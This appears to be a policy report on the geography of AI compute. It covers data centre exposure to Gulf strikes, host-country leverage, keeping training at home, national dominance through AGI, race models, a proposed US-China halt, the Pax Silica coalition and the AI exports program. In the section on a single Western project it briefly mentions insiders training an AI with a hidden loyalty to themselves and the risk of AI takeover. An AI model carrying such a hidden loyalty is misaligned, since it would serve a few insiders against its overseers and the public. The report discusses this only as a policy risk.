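Amazon's experience supports spreading data centres out, but over a much wider area than 100 km. Customers with copies of their data on another continent mostly recovered, while those who relied on Bahrain alone lost theirs. The UAE's new plan would force Iran to use more drones, but every site would still be within Iran's reach. Gulf governments made distant copies harder by requiring sensitive data to stay within their borders. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests that these governments keep copies outside the region that remain under their own law, according to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*.

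Banks and apps can guard against the loss of a site by keeping copies in several places, because copying data costs little. AI developers can do the same for inference. If a site in Abu Dhabi goes down, a developer can run the same weights in Canada, provided it has spare chips there. But every backup copy of the weights gives thieves another place to look, so spreading copies out, which is the best protection against missiles, conflicts with keeping few copies, which is the best protection against spies. A developer has to decide which danger is greater for each model.

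Backup is far harder for training, because a spare cluster costs as much as the first. If an enemy destroys a developer's only cluster, the developer may wait two years for a replacement. That is a strong reason to keep such clusters out of range of hostile drones and missiles, but not necessarily to keep them in the United States. Canada is hardly more exposed than Texas. Finland scored well in the Carnegie ranking but is more exposed, because it shares a long border with Russia.

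Data centres on home soil are not automatically safe either. The Iranian news agency Mehr reported that the analyst Brady Africk published satellite images in October 2026 showing damaged roofs at data centres linked to the Russian company Yandex in Vladimir and Kaluga, inside Russia. Those sites were vulnerable because an enemy could reach them. Distance helps protect American sites, but saboteurs could still reach them. The Brookings researchers note that an attacker can take a cluster offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling, without damaging any chips. New transformers are slow to arrive, so a campus without spares could stand idle for a long time.

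The strikes are therefore a good reason not to train frontier models in the Gulf while Iran remains hostile, but only a weak reason to rule out all foreign countries.

### Seizure and pressure from the host

A host government controls the land, the police and the power supply, so it could seize a data centre or threaten to close it. The Brookings researchers are more concerned about leverage that builds slowly. If American AI came to depend on foreign sites, their hosts could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. The researchers compare this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, though they think AI data centres are unlikely ever to become so concentrated. They add that Washington might end up committed to defending the sites.

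The danger of placing data centres abroad depends on how much of the total capacity a single host country holds. Even if the Abu Dhabi campus reaches 5 GW, it would have less than 5% of the AI capacity that Epoch AI expects worldwide in 2030, which is too little for the host to coerce the United States directly. The host could more easily put pressure on a company. With a fifth of the campus, OpenAI would have 1 GW there, roughly what it has at Abilene, and the threat of losing that much compute would give it a strong reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf.

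Treaties offer some protection, mostly through financial compensation. Nearly every investment treaty promises foreign investors full protection and security, but Al-Majed's *Protecting foreign investors amid missile attacks* explains that tribunals have read this as a duty to take reasonable care. A state need not pay for damage done by an enemy, but it may have to pay if its own forces take or loot the property. In 1997 a tribunal ordered Zaire to pay an American company $9 million after Zairean soldiers looted its property. Compensation can be difficult to collect. A Kuwaiti company won about $935 million from Libya in 2013 over a cancelled tourism project, but a Cairo court later annulled the award. Even prompt payment would do little to make up for a copied model or an interrupted training run.

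The host would also lose by seizing a site. Washington could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips by refusing export licences, and at the current pace of building worldwide, the seized machines' share of global AI computing capacity would fall to under a third of its original level within a year. The UAE has also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, and Washington could target that investment in retaliation. These deterrents work best on a government that wants to stay in the AI business for years, and would do little to stop one that wanted a single copy of the weights.

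### Which government can inspect?

American officials with the proper legal authority can enter a data centre in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi they need the host's consent or must rely on conditions that the operator accepted in return for an export licence. Partly for this reason, Egan wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, so that Washington can identify the most powerful new capabilities, secure them and use them.

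Host governments may use their own laws to compel companies to hand over data or change how they run a site. The Brookings researchers caution that even close allies have laws and intelligence services whose aims differ from America's. An operator could receive an order from Washington that the host's law forbids it to obey.

The US government can order a US operator to drop a customer even if the data centre is in Frankfurt. Such an order helps when officials already have a suspect, but it is much less useful for discovering a dangerous training run that nobody has reported, which takes inspectors, records and the right to enter. The limits of US legal reach abroad are therefore a stronger reason to keep training in the United States than to keep inference there. This reasoning is specific to the United States, since a Finnish regulator would gain from having the site in Finland. A coalition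 might also catch more problems if two governments inspected the same machines.

### Training at home, inference abroad

Both think tanks would let some work go abroad, but they disagree on the limits. Egan groups countries by how close they are to the United States and how powerful their machines are. Frontier training would stay in the United States and its closest allies. Australia and the United Kingdom, its partners in the AUKUS security pact, would be trusted frontier partners who could relieve US shortages. Other partners would get "subfrontier" compute, enough to run and adapt useful models but not to lead. Egan supports the big Gulf data centres if they have strict security safeguards and if limits stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. The report appeared in July 2025, eight months before drones hit the Gulf sites.

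The Brookings researchers ask which assets and workloads could go to which countries under what conditions, rather than whether frontier infrastructure should ever go abroad. They see the greatest risk at sites that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research. Only inference gains much from being near its users, so there is little disadvantage in keeping training at home. The conditions for hosting would depend on the host's laws, its security services, its alignment with the United States and the nationality of the operator. The researchers have not yet settled on a list of acceptable places, which is due in papers over the nine months from August 2026. The papers are funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which uses data centres in the Gulf.

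If the United States required training to stay at home but allowed inference abroad, no host country could halt the development of the next model, and American inspectors could reach the sites where new abilities first appear. The rule would do little to prevent theft, because foreign sites would still need a model's weights to run it. It would also be hard to enforce, since many chips can do both training and inference, and researchers use large amounts of inference to test and improve models. Inspectors would have to check what the machines were doing as well as what the operator had promised.

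Egan's dividing line has a related weakness. Training efficiency is doubling every eight months, so two years from now a cluster that is safely behind the frontier today could train a model as capable as one that needs eight times as much compute now. A limit set relative to American compute would preserve the American lead, but it would not stop partners from eventually training models as capable as those that worry US officials today.

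How much compute the rule would allow abroad depends on how the industry divides its work between training and inference. The International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference", and the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to need more energy than training from 2027. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute were less sure in 2025, because strong demand could also push developers to train bigger models. If the IEA and McKinsey are right, most AI compute could eventually be located abroad without breaking the rule, and many more copies of the weights could be there too.

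Developers could limit that exposure by running their newest models only at home for the first few months and sending them abroad later, when a stolen copy would be worth less. Most users would hardly notice the delay from the extra distance. Banks and hospitals whose national laws forbid sending data to the United States would have to use older models, and those customers are concentrated in the countries a coalition would be trying to attract.

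## Would spreading data centres stop one country from dominating through AI?

A rule that kept frontier training in the United States would also leave one government with authority over the world's most capable models. If AI stays a useful tool, other countries can buy it much as they buy software. The stakes are far higher if developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and then superintelligence. The argument that one country could then dominate all the others has four steps:

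1. American companies build the first AGI, in American data centres and under American law.
2. Huge numbers of copies do research, engineering and office work, so the American economy outgrows all the others and the gap keeps widening.
3. The United States turns its lead into weapons that no other country can match or deter.
4. Every other country then depends on American politics. If a president or a small group seized control of the AI, nobody abroad would be strong enough to stop them.

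The first step is likely on present trends, since the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The American government openly wants the second. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let industrialising countries pull away from the rest, and describes the administration's policies as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance".

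### Would an early lead last?

Economies today grow by a roughly steady percentage, so an economy eight times the size of another stays about eight times the size. AGI could change this, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Once machines can do the work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output, so larger economies grow faster. In Forethought's simplest version, a country's growth rate is its output multiplied by a constant, k. Its output after t years is then Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its output at the start.

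Suppose a leader with 60% of world output starts out growing 3% a year, and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, starts out growing 2%. Under this formula, the leader has about 86% of world output after 30 years and 98% after 33. The formula then predicts infinite output, which is impossible, so it is a guide only to the direction of change.

To dominate, the leading country has to start with more than half of world output, because the others can trade with one another and grow together. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%.

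Copying is a bigger obstacle to domination by one country than spreading data centres. Latecomers can buy, take apart or steal what the leader had to invent, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American model teaches workers in a German factory to build better robots, those robots will be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a determined effort to stop technology from spreading, which would cost its own companies sales. It thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely group to try, because they already produce more than half of world output and could extend today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. Such a coalition could therefore dominate the countries outside it.

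In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower in AI thousands of times under different assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up, but in others a modest early lead kept growing, even when AI did not speed up its own improvement. In one scenario, AI workers were no more productive than people, and the leader's advantages in technology, use and hardware would each have halved in about three and a half years if nothing had renewed them. The leader still pulled away over twenty years, because using AI improved it, better AI spread faster, and the extra income bought more hardware. Followers did much better when they acted while the gap was small. The model assumes that countries can control their AGI, and several of its most important values are guesses. The simulations are good evidence that lasting dominance is possible, but not of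 how likely it is.

The military step is the least certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the fear that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through, leaving other nuclear powers unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods. Even a mistaken fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

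### Reasons to want several strong powers

If several countries had advanced AI, a coup or a slide into authoritarian rule in one of them would not determine everyone's future. At least one of several democracies would probably survive, whereas a single one might not, and other countries could learn from their different ways of governing AI.

Coalition members could also restrain one another. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that they would insist on checks because each would fear the others. He adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a majority of a group is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. If one leader in ten wanted to be a dictator, a country acting alone would have a 10% chance of having such a leader. The chance that at least three leaders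 out of five wanted this would be under 1%, if their ambitions were independent. That protection disappears if one member holds most of the votes.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could grow into a world government. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, with major benefits for countries outside the coalition.

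Having several strong powers might also make a negotiated slowdown more likely, because a country with its own data centres or chip factories has something to bargain with. "Plan A", which Thomas Larsen and others published in July 2026, calls for a deal between all the major powers. Under the plan, companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. But the plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China. Other countries could push for that agreement, but their own slowdown would achieve little without it.

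### Reasons to fear them

Having more developers raises the chance that one of them will be reckless. Building AGI is faster with less regard for safety, so rivals are tempted to neglect it, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Dangerous technologies such as new biological weapons are harder to contain when more governments can develop them. Coalitions also decide slowly. MacAskill lists bureaucracy as a main drawback of his own coalition proposal, since it could cause the coalition to fall behind or make serious mistakes.

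Spreading AI among rivals could also remove the lead that lets a cautious country slow down. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, and that pausing removes the risk but slows a country down.

In a simplified version of this choice, two states are equally capable, and if one races while the other pauses, the racing state is certain to finish first. The payoff is 1 for winning safely and −C for a catastrophe.

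| | Loser gets nothing | Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each state if both pause | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Value to a state that races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.85 − 0.15C |
| Keeping the pause pays if C is above | 2.3 | 1.3 |

If the loser gets nothing, a state will keep to the pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser can still do fairly well, that threshold falls to 1.3 times. A state so far ahead that it would win even after pausing should always pause, because pausing is worth 1 to it and racing is worth at most 0.85.

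In the full model, too, states are most tempted to race when the two sides are nearly level. That is a good reason not to help a hostile rival catch up, but a weaker reason to keep compute from friendly countries, particularly if an agreement guarantees each of them a share of the gains. Trust also matters: in the simplified version, a state that expects its rival to race always does better to race too, because pausing alone leaves the danger in place.

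Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not go to war to prevent such a lead and that Washington would want to slow down once it had one. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

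### One Western project or several?

The most careful comparison of concentrated and divided AI development is Forethought's 2024 paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* It examines what would happen if the US government merged the Western developers or closed all but one. "Western" means mostly American, because the authors expected no serious contenders outside the United States and China.

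A single project would end most racing among Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it. Competition sometimes helps safety, for example when companies examine one another's models or publish safety research to look responsible. A single project's effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling compute might widen the American lead, but bureaucracy could shrink it, and China might respond by merging its own developers.

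The paper raises stronger concerns about power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best models to the rest of the world. It would work more closely with the president, and insiders could more easily train an AI with a hidden loyalty to themselves. The government could impose checks and later drop them, whereas competing companies restrain one another without being told to.

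One project and several smaller ones are also close on security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China would try harder to break in, and a very large project might have as many staff and buildings to guard as several small ones.

The paper calls the overall effect of merging AI projects "very unclear", but its authors guess that merging would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They put the risk of an AI takeover below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and accept that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. They also think that how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are. They add that if the developers were spread over several countries, merging them would be more useful, because no single government could regulate the race, but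 also more dangerous, because it would concentrate more power.

Washington has not merged the companies into a single project since 2024, but power has still become more concentrated because five American technology companies own a growing share of the world's AI compute. The White House now seeks dominance, which makes a well-designed, restrained national project harder to imagine and strengthens the authors' guess.

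There is probably less time available now too, because AI does much of the engineering behind new models. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That request makes racing between countries a more pressing question than racing between American companies.

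### Buildings and authority

People who favour spreading AI across countries often conflate putting data centres in more places with giving more governments a say over what happens in them.

Suppose the United States, Canada, Finland and Australia agree to place two-thirds of their combined AI compute outside the United States. American cloud companies run every site, and a developer in San Francisco supplies the model. Washington later restricts the newest version to American agencies and orders the developer to cut off the other three governments. The developer and the operators, all bound by American law, comply. Canada could cut the power to a site in Alberta, and that threat might make Washington hesitate, but cutting the power would not give Canada the model. It would not delay the next model either if training takes place only in the United States.

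American companies already run AI hubs abroad, and the host countries have gained little say over the models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Washington can regulate machines in other countries because it controls exports of the chips.

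A coalition could also share authority without spreading the data centres. It could keep every machine in Texas and still require several governments to approve each training run. But American officials could take over the site in a crisis, leaving the partners with only a broken treaty. MacAskill's design spreads both authority and data centres. It places half the data centres outside the United States and gives all the founding members a way to disable them, though it also gives Washington 52% of the votes. Hosting data centres abroad is therefore most useful for protecting rights that the partners have already secured. Without those rights, hosting gives them rent, jobs and the power to interrupt the service.

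### A coalition without China

A US-led coalition might protect its members from American domination but still make the world more dangerous. If the members plan to outgrow authoritarian countries, China has a strong reason to race them. MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence and think American companies have exaggerated the threat, but they warn that talk of a race could provoke a real one. However, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. China also wants to build its own international institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, so two rival blocs are a real possibility.

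American chip controls already give China a motive to build its own supply chain. A coalition would strengthen that motive most if it aimed to keep China behind permanently. Its members could reduce the danger by offering non-members access to useful models if those countries limit their own frontier training, though Beijing might see this as a demand to accept second place.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It is unclear which incidents the channel would cover.

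Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

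### The proposal for a US-China halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, want the United States and China to stop the AI race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore want the two governments to lead a worldwide ban, possibly for decades.

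The ban would limit how many calculations, or FLOP, a developer may use to train a model. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models that already look modest, though people could keep using existing models. Governments would find AI chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence work. Any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their rated speed, would need about four years to reach the upper limit.

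Because training keeps getting more efficient, a fixed limit on calculations would become less effective every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and more forceful disruption later.

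The plan would end the American lead, give up some of the benefits of better AI, and possibly expose secrets to foreign inspectors. The researchers also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and scientists. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the monitoring would start now for protection that people may not need for a long time.

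The halt would also treat other countries unevenly. Nobody could use superintelligence to dominate them, but the council in charge would begin with only the United States and China, and others would join later if those two agreed. The location of data centres would matter much less under a halt than under a coalition, provided inspectors could find and enter them, which would be easier with fewer sites.

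MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which put aside their hostility to defeat a common enemy. The main weakness of the comparison is that Britain and the Soviet Union could see the German army, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

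Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Even some supporters of the dialogue want to keep it small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical advice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, but not negotiate arms control or discuss export controls. To allow for this reluctance, the MIRI researchers propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures. The new incident channel could be one such measure if the two governments decide what they will report.

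## What is the US-led coalition Pax Silica, and what do its members agree to?

The United States has agreed on little more than talks with China, but it has signed up 24 other countries and the European Union to Pax Silica, a coalition that covers everything from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Pax Silica is the closest existing thing to the network of partners that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose. However, its founding text is not binding and gives members no vote on where frontier data centres are located or who may use them. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, designed and leads the coalition.

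### How the coalition grew

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington in December 2025, with Taiwan, Canada and the EU attending as guests. Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, and the UAE followed two days later. India's absence from the first group caused alarm in New Delhi. Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration* reports that the American ambassador welcomed India as a "co-founder" when it signed in February.

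| When | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February | India | 10 |
| March to May | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June | European Union, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Portugal | 24 |
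| July | Italy | 25 |
| By 1 December | Paraguay | 26 |

Some counts published in the spring are one higher. GovCon Exec gave a total of twelve when Sweden joined, and dpa-AFX's *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) called Norway the fifteenth signatory but named only fourteen. GovCon Exec's list included Greece, which did not formally sign until 23 June, so officials had probably counted it early.

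The later totals match the table. Helberg gave a total of 24 on 26 June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, listed 25 in August. On 1 December Helberg said there were 26 and named Paraguay as the latest to join, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026).

These totals are correct only if the Netherlands is not a signatory, although some lists include it. In April the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described the Netherlands as a partner that had chosen not to sign despite repeated American approaches. Taiwan is also a partner but not a signatory. This means that the home governments of ASML and TSMC, the two companies that the world's advanced chips depend on most, have not signed in their own names, though the EU's signature covers the Netherlands indirectly.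 Of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, only Canada and France are missing. Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that his country plans to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

At a summit in Washington on 25 June, 35 signatories backed a separate statement on AI opportunity. They promised to promote regulation that favours innovation, work together on AI and mobilise private companies, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Signing the statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, and at least eleven of the 35 were not members at the time, so headlines about a "35-nation alliance" overstate its size.

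### What the declaration commits a member to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long, and its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage", "believe" and "intend". Treaties usually create duties with the word "shall", which appears nowhere in it. The members' shared aims include:

- partnering on every part of the AI supply chain, including energy, minerals, chips, computing power and frontier models;
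- reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers;
- acting against dumping and overcapacity, meaning subsidised goods that undercut other producers;
- cooperating to enforce their own rules that protect sensitive technology and infrastructure;
- building trusted networks, including data centres.

The phrase "their respective policies" on sensitive technology means that Australia, for example, continues to enforce its own laws and helps other members enforce theirs, but does not have to copy American export controls. Members may also take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade, and each government can decide what is appropriate.

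The closest thing to a promise of access to AI is a line in which members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner, and the line has guaranteed little in practice. In June 2026, the month of the summit, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its two newest models for all foreign nationals, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. That included citizens of the other member countries. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the department's November chip rules added Singapore, a founding signatory, to the countries that need a licence to buy advanced chips. Singapore could argue that this goes against the spirit of the declaration, but there is no tribunal to hear the complaint.

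The declaration does not name China or stop members from buying Chinese equipment. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and its Chinese-led counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The declaration has no procedure for joining or leaving, no secretariat, no budget and no penalties. It also does not cover who may approve a training run, inspect a data centre or share in the gains from much more capable AI. Its only reference to safety is the phrase "trustworthy systems".

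*Pax Silica*, an early assessment by the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, concluded that the declaration introduces no new chip policy and mainly gives a grand name to deals Washington was already making. That is still a fair reading of the text. But the declaration's weakness also made it easy to sign. Germany and Greece joined through their ambassadors and the EU through a senior Commission official, and none of them had to change a law. A binding treaty on export controls would have taken years, and probably far fewer governments would have accepted it.

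Governments have also interpreted Pax Silica according to their own hopes. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". In India, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that membership would greatly benefit the country's chip industry, but the declaration does not promise India a factory or any money. Parts of the Indian press saw a group that could use its control over chokepoints in chipmaking against outsiders, but the State Department had always described the coalition as more about AI than chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

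### Four projects

Helberg says he wants "tangible projects" alongside policy discussions. Four have received most of the attention.

The first is an investor consortium, which he announced in March to finance energy and mineral supply chains. By December the initiative had a $250 million fund, less than 1% of the cost of the first phase of Stargate UAE. That could help finance a mine or a refinery but would not affect where the largest data centres go. Members may add more. The Atlantic Council counted at least three that had made commitments through their state investment funds. It also recommended a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals, to give those countries a reason to sell to the coalition.

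Pax Pass is a system for moving AI-related goods through Panama. Approved shippers would get faster processing, and officials would verify the cargo and use AI to judge which shipments are risky. The United States is giving Panama $50 million for the platform, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The State Department launched the programme in August, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports. Advanced chips usually travel by air, so makers of heavier equipment such as transformers may benefit most.

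Through the Foundry School partnership, Stanford University will develop a seminar on advanced manufacturing and later share the curriculum with universities in member countries. The program addresses a shortage of skilled workers. The Atlantic Council warned that the coalition's plans would stall without enough clean-room engineers, power-plant operators and materials scientists, and suggested letting skilled workers move freely among members. Free movement would go much further than a shared curriculum and would require changes to immigration law.

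The largest project is an industrial zone of 4,000 acres (1,620 hectares) at New Clark City, north of Manila, which the two governments announced when the Philippines joined in April. The state agency in charge expects the finished zone to bring $40 billion to $70 billion of investment and 130,000 to 190,000 jobs, according to SunStar's *Palace* (2026). Work has hardly begun. Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026) reports that officials admitted at a Senate hearing in August that foreign investors had not yet submitted a development plan and that they themselves had not finished consulting local people.

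The main dispute is over whose law applies. In May the agency's head, Joshua Bingcang, said that the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under US law, with diplomatic immunity for US personnel, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. In November the governments were still negotiating over governance, and about 200 Indigenous Aeta people faced possible relocation from part of the site, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says* (2026).

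President Trump visited Manila on 18 November, amid protests, and left without an agreement on the zone. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) argues that the delay gives the Philippine public time to demand openness and protection for workers and communities. Trade officials still hope to sign a framework by the end of the year. On 1 December Helberg said that about 30 companies had expressed interest, but he did not name them or give a date.

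### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Helberg convened what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", where ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*, which cites the Financial Times. Two weeks later, the Daily Tribune still reported only nine partners besides the United States in its account of his press briefing.

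The second declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full with a State Department note, defines "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure," terms the first declaration uses without explanation.

Goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and production equipment that AI supply chains need count as sensitive technologies if their theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their misuse would seriously endanger the signatories' security. Chipmaking machines clearly qualify. The weights of a frontier model probably do too, as a kind of software, although the text does not mention them.

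Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains and essential services depend on, including ports, communications, energy supplies and the digital platforms that manage them. Data centres are not named, but they would be hard to exclude. The definition covers disruption, hostile control and data exposure. An Iranian drone strike on a site in Abu Dhabi would therefore count as an attack on something all ten governments have declared worth protecting, but the declaration does not require any of them to send air defences.

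Both definitions cover outsiders and thieves. If Washington lawfully ordered an American company to stop serving an Indian customer, neither would obviously apply, because a partner government would not be a "hostile" actor. The signatories promise to defend one another's supply chains against enemies but have said nothing about interruptions from within the coalition. This is the most important omission for countries that worry mainly about depending on the United States.

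The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on these subjects:

1. policy frameworks that favour innovation;
2. the adoption of AI in important sectors;
3. cooperation along the AI supply chain;
4. "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security;
5. the security and resilience of AI.

The department has not explained what a safe harbour would be. Frontier training is not a separate subject, though the fifth group could take it up. The text uses "super intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that for "some participants" this means artificial intelligence, but not what it means for the others. The difference could matter because both definitions apply only to things that "SI supply chains" need.

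Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, said the Pax Silica declaration moved the partners from shared goals towards practical cooperation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. He used the phrase "Collaborative Sovereignty" for the idea that countries protect their independence best through alliances. The phrase fits countries that have something their partners need, as Israel does in chip design and cybersecurity, but a country that mostly buys from its partners would at best gain a more reliable supplier.

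### The American AI Exports Program

A separate program, the American AI Exports Program, helps consortia of American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 and put the Commerce Department in charge. The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program because the administration changed its terminology.

A full package consists of AI hardware, tools for preparing and labelling data, models, security measures, and applications for a particular industry. If Chile's health ministry wanted a system to read X-rays, it could choose a package from a catalogue that the Commerce Department promotes to foreign buyers. One American company would lead the consortium, and others would supply the chips, the model and the X-ray software. American officials would prioritise the export licence application, help find federal finance and deal directly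 with the Chilean government.

Whether the ministry gained any control would depend on what it bought. If it bought the machines, it would have the hardware, but if it bought a cloud service, the American operator would keep it. The think tank IFP recommended cloud services to the Commerce Department partly because the provider can check who the customers are and cut off access, and because regular payments tie customers to American infrastructure for years. IFP also warned that most countries want American technology without depending on America, and that buyers may see long-term partnerships as coercive. For the most reluctant buyers, it suggested putting the data centres in their own countries and using chips that keep data encrypted while processing it.

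The application period, from April to the end of June, drew 78 applications. On 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Selection brings government support but no export contract, so after sixteen months the programme has mainly produced a list of approved sellers. On 30 November the department was due to open a second route for consortia formed around a particular foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the parts the buyer wants.

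The companies value the support. Salesforce, a business software company, is on the list, and Stan (2026) notes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that chosen groups get priority in export reviews. It is less clear that the programme will lead to many sales that would not have happened anyway. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper, urge the administration to use the programme for foreign policy goals instead of approving deals that companies would pursue regardless. IFP's figures support their concern. American companies already made more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. The two federal agencies likely to provide finance have about $305 billion to spend over six years on projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud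 companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

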